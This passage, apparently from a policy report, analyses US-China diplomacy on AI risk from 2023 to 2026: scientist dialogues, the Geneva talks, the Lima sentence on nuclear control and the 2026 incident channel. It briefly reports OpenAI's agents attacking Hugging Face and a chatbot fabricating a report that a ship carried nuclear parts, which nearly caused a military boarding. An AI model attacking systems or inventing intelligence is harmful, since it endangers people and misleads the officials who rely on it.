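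In April 2026, at the Royal Society in London, the scientists turned to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains their full statement. They predicted that within a year people with few resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to make those levels legally binding. They wrote that delays were particularly important for open-weight models, and that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

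The open format lets anyone see how the scientists' views have changed and whether developers who sign keep their word. Zhipu's record is poor. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but in 2025 the company had still not kept its Seoul summit pledge. AISI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face suggest that models have since reached the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks, but by late 2026 neither the United States nor China had made that red line law.

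### Advice to organisers

Guest, Aird and Heide published their advice on 31 October 2023, just as the series was starting. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Heide had helped develop the Ditchley meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. The three drew on the literature about unofficial diplomacy and on older meetings, especially the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms.

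Guest and colleagues recommended neutral places such as Switzerland or Singapore, good translation and time for people to get to know one another. They suggested inviting people from other countries too, so that the meeting would look less like a contest between the United States and China. They advised organisers to avoid partisan funding, because Pugwash lost credibility in the United States by relying on a funder whom many Americans thought biased towards communism. They also advised making sure participants understand how little influence some of the others have. Otherwise an American might feel betrayed if a Chinese professor argued for caution and the professor's university then did the opposite.

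They named three ways in which a meeting could do harm:

- **It could make people keener to race.** Participants may leave more excited about powerful AI, or more worried about falling behind, than they were when they arrived. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to keep to safety and to avoid dwelling on military uses, which people tend to see as a contest.
- **It could damage the people who attend.** Others at home may accuse them of helping an adversary, and officials may think that they are trying to run their own foreign policy.
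- **It could spread know-how.** A conversation about safety can reveal how to build a stronger model, which gives rivals a boost and makes companies less willing to send their staff. The authors suggested a rule against sharing technical specifics, and participants who would keep to it.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue suggests that the warning about military subjects was too broad. Its members have discussed mostly military subjects since 2019, and using invented countries and mixed teams seems to have kept the discussion from becoming a contest. The danger to people's careers is harder to dismiss. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared being attacked for contact with communists, and a researcher who meets Chinese colleagues today could face similar suspicion.

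Guest and colleagues thought that keeping speakers' names private would do more good than harm at a meeting of experts, but they accepted that it reduced accountability. They thought it might do more harm than good at meetings between governments. They also didn't think it possible or desirable to hide participants' identities from governments, even if the public didn't know who was there.

Organisers can protect a frank discussion and still publish its results. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an off-the-record meeting in Beijing, but it names the participants and records what they agreed. The Geneva meetings could have produced something similar without quoting anybody.

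### How an idea reaches a government

Two American participants in another unofficial series, on military AI, explained part of the process in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Their group had played out a scenario in which a weapon from "Green-Land" hits an aircraft from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot. Green-Land blames the algorithm. The players realised that in a crisis between the United States and China nobody would believe this. An idea that starts this way could become policy in five steps:

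1. The experts turn the problem into a proposal. In this case they worked on standards for investigating accidents, so that Blue-Land could trust Green-Land to find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault.
2. They find out what their own officials think. The American team met Pentagon officials before it took the draft standards to Thailand in May 2024.
3. The two teams argue over the wording. Either can propose a compromise without committing its government.
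4. Each team tells its officials what the other would accept. The Americans planned to return to the Pentagon, and one of them said that former officials could also debrief old colleagues "over a beer". In China, scholars who advise the party or the State Council can do the same.
5. Officials who like the idea recommend it to their leaders, who may raise it in official talks or adopt it at home. They can change it, and they needn't say where it came from.

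Most ideas probably don't make it through every step. The fifth step also makes success hard to prove, because the deniability that makes officials willing to listen also hides where the ideas they adopt came from.

Some critics object that Chinese participants have to report home, but a proposal would be useless if it never reached Chinese officials. One of the American participants told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind because an intelligence report would deliver their message faster. This answers the objection when the Americans want the message to arrive, but not when an American engineer lets slip how their company trained a model, since that would go into the same report.

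### Did any idea get through?

Participants say the unofficial talks contributed to two agreements between Biden and Xi. The first was to hold official talks on AI, which the presidents agreed to do when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. An anonymous American participant told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's results without the unofficial talks, which had made officials comfortable with a complicated subject. That is plausible, but both governments had other reasons to take an interest in AI. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and Britain had just held its AI summit. The second agreement was that humans should control nuclear launches, which Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima in November 2024. Kahl pointed out that the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had agreed on this principle first. He was right about the order, but that doesn't show that the presidents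 got the idea from the dialogue.

The evidence from inside China is better, and some of it comes from people who took no part in the talks. After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues concluded that contact with foreign scientists had helped to make AI safety a respectable subject for Chinese policy. The group that built the China AI Safety and Development Association included Fu, Yao and Xue, all regulars at IDAIS. But Singer and colleagues credited a wider set of meetings and statements than IDAIS alone, including the British summit.

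The testing process that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 looks like a closer match. Its yellow and red lines resemble the warning thresholds and red lines in the Venice statement, which two researchers from the laboratory had signed ten months earlier. But the Venice statement built on thresholds that companies had already adopted, so the laboratory could have taken the idea directly from those companies. Either way, Chinese scientists were discussing the method with foreign colleagues before a state-backed laboratory used it.

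There are fewer signs that the scientists' dialogues influenced the American government. IDAIS recorded meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with senior American officials at its first four dialogues. The Americans who signed were mostly academics, with a few people from companies and non-profit groups. The difference may simply reflect where the meetings took place. Even so, the scientists had a better chance to persuade Beijing than Washington, which matters if the talks are meant to change what both countries do.

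In 2026 the American government took up one of the scientists' concerns. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that official talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The London statement had dealt with the same danger. But models had become much better at cyberattacks that spring, and officials could have noticed this without the scientists. Some of the Chinese experts were also lobbying publicly by then. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked in January for the official dialogue to resume, and Fu called for cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

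These talks probably helped a group of scientists in China gain influence, so the complaint that they change nothing is too strong. But none of the three series has led to a binding rule in either country.

To find out why officials might resist, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people in 2026 to rate 12 possible subjects for an official dialogue. Seven were former American officials with experience of talks with China, and six came from unofficial talks and AI safety. Both groups thought the subjects valuable. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of leading to progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every subject. The poll was small and included only Kimmel's contacts and referrals, so it can't show which group is right. But the former officials' doubts deserve some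 weight, because they have watched China suspend talks over unrelated disputes and leave a crisis line unanswered. Experts who have spent years together on a proposal may find it easier to convince one another than to convince the officials who would have to negotiate it.

Unofficial talks still have a role alongside official ones. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment suggested that unofficial talks could handle the less sensitive exchanges about how to detect dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, leaving the rest to governments. Kimmel wanted officials to tell the experts what they most needed to know, and to stay in closer touch with the unofficial talks. A team drafting rules for accident investigations, for example, could then find out early whether the Pentagon would ever let a Chinese official read the results.

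## The first official talks: Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed a wide range of risks and announced no agreement beyond a willingness to keep talking. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi endorsed a single sentence about nuclear weapons. Their governments had negotiated that sentence in private for more than a year.

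### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Both efforts grew out of the summit that Biden and Xi held in November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists official talks on AI among the summit's three main agreements. The presidents also agreed to restore military contacts and to work to end Chinese exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

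American officials had hoped for something more specific. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States would seek a global accord to prevent any AI program from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. This looked like an easy place to start. One expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree".

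Xi did not agree at Woodside. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* called the American aim too ambitious, because the two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI. Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. The two governments left Woodside with a formal meeting on AI risks in general still to arrange, and an open-ended private conversation about nuclear weapons.

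### Seven hours in a hotel

The day before the Geneva meeting, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) named Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center as the leaders of the American delegation. Chhabra directed technology policy at the National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials would join them. The White House said the purpose was to exchange views on how each government understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI. In the South China Morning Post (2024), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said that China joined such discussions to gain insight and influence, and to present itself as a responsible power.

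Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. It also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Americans also wanted to rank the risks of military AI, exchange information on how to test systems, and get China to commit to keeping humans involved in nuclear command.

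The governments published separate accounts the next day (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The table compares the White House readout with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's, in a translation by Geopolitechs, a blog on technology and geopolitics.

| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
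| Officials named | Chhabra and Center, but nobody from China | Yang, Center and Chhabra, as co-chairs |
| AI risks | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to benefit from it | AI brings both opportunities and risks, and should be beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Countries should keep building a global consensus | The United Nations should lead work on a global framework and standards |
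| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Neither government mentioned pathogens, loss of control, nuclear weapons or chips by name. The public could tell that the officials had quarrelled, but not what they had told each other about dangerous models.

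An important disagreement became public six weeks later, when Chhabra took a question about the Geneva talks at a conference in June. According to The Washington Times, he said that autonomous systems should not get near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and that China had not accepted this position.

### Why the meeting stalled

Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). They said the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which the Chinese saw as another attempt to hold their country back. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes more bluntly in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent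 leading technical experts while China sent diplomats "who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips".

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also blames the mismatch between the delegations. In 2024 the Americans turned down a bargain that Singer calls "chips for safety". The United States would have eased its controls on advanced chips in return for China's promise of stronger safety measures, a case of issue linkage. Chhabra said in June 2024 that the talks were not a place to negotiate American technology controls.

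The Americans had good reason to refuse China's demand for access to advanced chips. A Chinese company could use the chips for years, including to build dangerous models. The United States would have struggled to check whether China was keeping its safety promises, and could not have taken the chips back if it wasn't. But the refusal left China with little to gain from the talks, since its officials wanted to discuss access and the Americans were offering to discuss risks. China-US Focus noted that American officials were also reluctant to work with China on developing AI. None of the participants' accounts describes a Chinese offer that specified chips and safety measures, so the demand may never have gone much further than a complaint.

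The Chinese delegation also included officials from the ministries and the regulator that deal with AI, and Chhabra and Center worked on policy themselves, so the two sides did not divide neatly into experts and diplomats. The bigger difference was who led. As the blog Geopolitechs pointed out soon after the meeting, the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave the lead to its North America department rather than its arms control department, which negotiates on global AI rules. Officials whose job is to manage relations with the United States could hardly leave out China's main grievance against it. Geopolitechs concluded that China saw the talks much as it had seen talks on climate change, primarily as part of the wider relationship and only secondarily as a way to address AI safety.

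Ryan Hass of Brookings puts more of the blame on poor preparation. In a Brookings podcast, he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they could achieve. They'd had six months after Woodside to settle these differences. If Hass is right, both governments were at fault, and a second meeting with an agreed agenda might have gone better.

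A better agenda would not have helped much if the Chinese officials did not believe in the danger. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang seemed convinced in private that AI required some form of cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans. He thought Chinese leaders were mainly interested in spreading AI through their economy, so loss of control struck them as abstract. They also tended to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. American negotiators would need to know which of them was right, because test results might persuade officials who honestly doubt the danger but not officials who play it down to get better terms.

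The Chinese side's view of the meeting comes mainly from the readout and from outside analysts. Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered it a success that the two sides could discuss the subject calmly at all. It said many Chinese experts had little confidence in the American approach because Chinese companies already had legal duties to assess their models, while Congress had passed no comparable law and nobody knew whether Biden's executive order on AI would survive the coming election. From China's point of view, the Americans were asking for restraint that they might not be able to impose on their own companies.

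In *Keeping the genie bottled* (2024), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and his colleague Zhang Xueyu put export controls first among the obstacles. They expected no early change in American policy and advised the two governments to start with small projects in areas that worried both.

The Geneva talks may have achieved something. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, admitted that they produced no significant results, but wrote that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Neither readout lists these areas, so outsiders cannot judge how much the officials agreed.

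### Why no second round followed

Wang and Sullivan met in Beijing in late August 2024, ten weeks before the American election, and agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", China Daily reported. After Trump won, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the talks, but told the Los Angeles Times that its members "didn't seem particularly interested".

The new administration saw AI mainly as a race. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Many believed that the United States had to speed up because the winner would take everything. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also described the Trump administration as lukewarm, and said AI negotiations between the two countries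 had concentrated on chips and computing power instead.

In January 2025 an editorial in the state-run China Daily, carried by the Macau Daily Times, blamed Biden's government, complaining that it had only "gone through the motions" of cooperating on AI. The size of the American delegation in Geneva and Sullivan's request to his successors both count against that complaint. Wang and Sullivan had agreed to another meeting but announced no date, which left the decision to whoever won the election.

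### How the governments reached the Lima sentence

The negotiation over nuclear weapons continued in private, and Chinese officials had several reasons to resist. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and is building more, so it has little reason to enter talks that could end in limits. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads against 3,708 American ones. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that China had avoided any discussion that might suggest it would restrain its build-up. He thought China might make an exception for AI.

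Sullivan later described two more obstacles. Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would be publicly disagreeing with Russia if it accepted the wording from the United States.

The public signs were still discouraging in September 2024, when officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI and adopted a non-binding text on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. China took part but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, in Lima, Xi endorsed the principle with Biden. China may have found the Lima wording easier to accept because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Seoul text called for human involvement in "all actions"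 bearing on their use.

American officials did not explain the change. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter in Lima asked whether the Chinese position had changed. Sullivan replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside but there was one now, and added, "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps."

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes on 16 November. Both governments then published the same 13 words in English, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents "affirmed" this need, and in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), they "stressed" it. The words do not mention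 AI and are connected to it only by their place in a paragraph about AI.

The two governments' accounts differed more in the text around that sentence. The White House wrote that the presidents had also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and had stressed developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The main Chinese readout left out both points. Later the same day, a spokesperson included them in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in wording close to the American version.

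### What the sentence commits them to

The Lima sentence is a political statement, not a treaty. The United States had already committed unilaterally to human control over nuclear decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

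On a plain reading, the sentence rules out a machine that decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not cover what happens before the decision. Suppose an AI warning system tells a president that missiles will land in eight minutes, a second AI system recommends a particular strike, and the president approves it. A human has made the decision, as the sentence requires, but AI systems supplied both the warning and the plan, and the president had no time to check either. In 1983 Petrov had to judge whether a satellite warning was real. A government could give that job to an AI system today and still say it was keeping to the Lima statement, as long as a person gave the final order.

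Automatic retaliation is another unclear case. According to The Washington Times, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that can launch missiles if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated, and Russia reportedly still uses it. If a Chinese or American leader switched on a similar system during a crisis, that leader's government could argue that a human had made the decision in advance, and the other government could reply that nobody was in control when the missiles were launched.

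The statement also does not address AI that helps one country find the other's mobile missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons this way might fire them early, even if a human made the decision.

Outsiders cannot check whether either government is keeping its word. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the silo looks the same whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. Inspectors would need to see the software and procedures through which a leader orders a launch. Governments guard these closely, because an enemy who understood them might be able to block the order. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left. Sullivan said more generally that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, and that discerning everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Neither readout mentions inspections or any exchange of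 information about command systems.

Verification would matter more if either leader had a strong reason to cheat. A leader who let a machine decide on a nuclear launch would give up the most important decision they might ever face, and Xi has no obvious reason to want that. So the promise is fairly easy to believe, but it is weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit that required it to give up something it wanted. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

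McGuire called the statement sensible but thought nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. The statement on military decisions from the 2026 talks is one test of that prediction.

### Did privacy make the difference?

The two efforts seem to support the case for quiet diplomacy. The governments had almost nothing to publish after a meeting they had announced with a broad agenda, but the presidents agreed to a sentence that the governments had prepared in private.

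Privacy could well have helped by reducing audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home when a public position or negotiation fails or looks weak. If the two governments had exchanged drafts in public, Chinese officials might have had to defend each change to Russia and to colleagues who distrust American proposals. In private, Wang could move from refusal to acceptance without explaining why, and because Sullivan said little in Lima, Wang did not have to explain it afterwards either.

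The Geneva talks and the negotiations over AI and nuclear weapons were about equally open. The public knew about the Geneva meeting and who led the American side, but the officials spoke in private. The public had also known since June 2023 that the United States wanted a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, and since Woodside that Sullivan and Wang would discuss it. The governments withheld only the drafts and the arguments over them. Chhabra even revealed in June 2024 that China had rejected the idea, and Xi accepted it five months later. The disclosure may have done no harm, or it may have made refusal more embarrassing.

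The most convincing alternative explanation is that the Lima sentence required much less. It dealt with one decision, and neither side had to give up anything it wanted. Export controls came up in Lima too. Xi objected to them and Biden defended them, according to Sullivan, but China could accept the sentence without getting any chips in return. In Geneva, the Americans wanted to discuss several dangers, and some of those discussions might have led to limits on Chinese AI companies.

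Agreement was also easier to reach at Lima because Sullivan and Wang answered directly to their presidents and had more than a year to settle a few words, with a summit as the deadline. The officials in Geneva were more junior and had one day.

Biden's approaching departure may also have helped. Xi could give him a final success without starting a long negotiation in which Biden would ask for more. China also wanted relations to stay steady during the handover, as its readout of the meeting made clear. However, an agreement with a departing president is worth less if the next one ignores it, and Sullivan said he had received no assurances from Trump's team.

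The Geneva and Lima talks were connected. Officials in Geneva discussed nuclear weapons, and the White House described the Lima statement as building on the earlier dialogue. Perhaps the Chinese refusal in May showed the Americans which wording would not work.

These explanations can all be partly true, and one case of each kind is too few to show how much each one mattered. Still, more privacy probably would not have made the Geneva meeting more successful, since the Chinese officials turned the conversation to chips with no reporters in the room.

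## The Trump-Xi talks on AI, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. By late November their governments had held one official round of talks on AI and announced two results, an incident channel and a continuing dialogue. Bessent then reported a third, an agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. China does not appear to have confirmed it. The two governments have published only a few sentences about any of this, so much of this account relies on unnamed sources.

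### Contacts before the Beijing summit

Trump's second administration at first showed little interest in AI talks with China. The first public sign of a change came shortly before the May summit, when people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that both governments were considering official talks on AI risk. According to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which summarised the newspaper's report, Bessent was leading the American side. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had discussed setting up a channel, but the Americans were still waiting for China to name Bessent's counterpart.

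The sources said the talks could cover models that behave in unexpected ways, autonomous military systems, and the misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state groups. On the record, the Chinese embassy in Washington said only that China was ready to discuss how to reduce AI risks.

Unofficial talks continued at the same time. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive, was discussing frontier models and technical safeguards with people from Tsinghua and major AI companies. The largest Chinese companies had stayed out of the private Geneva meetings in 2023.

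Fear of AI hacking probably helped bring both governments to the talks. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times, in its article reconstructing the 2024 Geneva meeting, attributed the renewed talks to fear of an AI breakthrough.

Sullivan recalled in that article that Chinese leaders had found loss of control abstract in 2024. Mythos was a more concrete threat. Chinese officials could worry about an American model breaking into a Chinese bank without needing a theory about runaway AI, and concern about Mythos was reportedly one reason China considered restricting its own best models that summer. American officials could expect Chinese companies to build something similar within months and perhaps publish the weights.

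The dates fit this explanation, but they don't prove it. The Journal's sources listed broader dangers than hacking, and both governments were looking for summit topics anyway.

### Beijing, 13–15 May

Relations were poor when Trump left for Beijing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed recent American sanctions on Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil and on three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces. China had ordered its companies not to comply with American sanctions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had also accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

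The summit went ahead, and both governments claimed to have achieved stability, but they meant different things by it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published two days after the visit, presented a package of practical gains. The presidents had also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that the Americans promoted deals while the Chinese promoted a doctrine.

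The visit produced an agreement to talk about AI. China announced the new dialogue afterwards, as the blog Geopolitechs reported. Scholars at Fudan University thought the meeting had helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework. American specialists were more cautious, discussing the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum published by Stanford University.

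Two months later, Chinese officials were still saying only that they were willing to start. On 24 July, after reports that Trump expected to discuss AI with Xi, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the presidents' "important consensus" on the subject, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

### New York, 20 September

The next details also came from unnamed sources. In Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), two people briefed on the plans said that Bessent would lead talks in mid-September, the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. One of them said the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about such attacks. A White House official told Reuters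 that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September".

Thirteen days after that report, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the subject one sentence at the end of a short report on trade. On 24 September the Chinese Commerce Ministry made more of it. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, the ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, and named He and Bessent as the lead officials. (Officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism.)

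Reuters' sources were therefore right about Bessent and only a few days off on the date, but wrong about the format. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the officials also discussed tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and extending a trade truce. This may explain the White House denial, since the officials discussed AI at a trade meeting rather than a separate one.

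Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reported that He, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, talked behind closed doors for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters. It is unknown how much of that time they spent on AI.

Bessent told the public more than the Chinese did. He said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). He also said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November and wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026). The results that the governments announced that month did not include the idea that laboratories should police themselves.

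Two days before the New York talks, CNN published a story about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. As Huxiu retold it, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot that spring to assess the ship, and the chatbot produced a report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were gathering to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was baseless. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

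Huxiu suggested that this near miss led to the incident channel. CNN's story cannot have prompted the talks, because the Journal's sources had already described plans for them in May. American officials may have had the incident itself in mind since the spring, but neither government's announcement connected it with the channel.

### Washington, 24 September

Trump and Xi met at the White House four days after the New York talks. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the main points. The two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for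 SI incidents".

China confirmed both agreements the next day, when its foreign ministry published its own list of eight results. Huxiu noted that the list included the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

The governments used different names for the technology. The White House reported that the presidents had agreed to call it "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. But Xi said "AI" while standing next to Trump on the day of the summit, and Chinese officials and state media have kept using the ordinary term since. China may have accepted the new name for American documents only. The difference could cause trouble if an official takes "superintelligence" in its usual sense, as AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent isn't an "SI incident".

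The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A month later, Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Right after the summit, Wang had described the purpose more narrowly, as jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

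A smaller change in wording may help China bring up export controls on chips. In May the White House based the new relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September it added "respect". Wang said that respect includes respecting the other country's "core interests and major concerns". American export controls are among China's major concerns about technology, so a Chinese negotiator could use the American fact sheet to argue that they belong in the talks.

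The two governments agreed to the incident channel in principle. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would tell the other. Huxiu added that China had not publicly named an office to run its end, and that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security.

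In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that many Chinese developers use. The American proposal covers incidents that affect national security, and an American official could reasonably decide that an attack on a private company did not qualify. A Chinese official who then read about the attack in the news could reasonably feel that the channel had failed.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts cited in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

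### Private talks and public refusals

While Bessent negotiated the channel, Trump said publicly that he wanted no new controls on AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On the morning of the summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

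Hours later Xi told reporters at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg concluded that the administration's public posture didn't fully match its private diplomacy.

Part of the contradiction disappears because an incident channel doesn't limit what any company may build. A president can refuse to regulate OpenAI and still want a Chinese official to call if a Chinese AI agent attacks an American power company. Kratsios made roughly this distinction when he accepted dialogue and rejected global governance. The White House had less reason to fear an incident channel than the broader proposal Amodei made to the UN Security Council the day before the summit. Amodei wanted countries to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build a global alert system and ways to verify the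 agreements.

Bessent's later plans are harder to reconcile with Trump's position. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is of little use if failing has no consequences, and a rule delaying the release of a model that failed would be a guardrail.

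Trump was also wrong about at least China's public position, which was not to leave AI "exactly where it is". China already requires companies to assess their chatbots before release, and Wang wanted worldwide rules. In July China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and Roytburg reported that China presented it to poorer countries as a way to share AI. China gains from looking like the responsible power, so its calls for rules don't prove that it would accept strict ones.

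Because Trump and Bessent differ, Chinese negotiators in 2026 have to judge whether a promise from Bessent about testing would hold if Trump contradicted it in a social media post. Chinese experts had a similar concern in 2024, when they doubted that Biden's rules on AI would survive the coming election.

### Finance and trade officials in the lead

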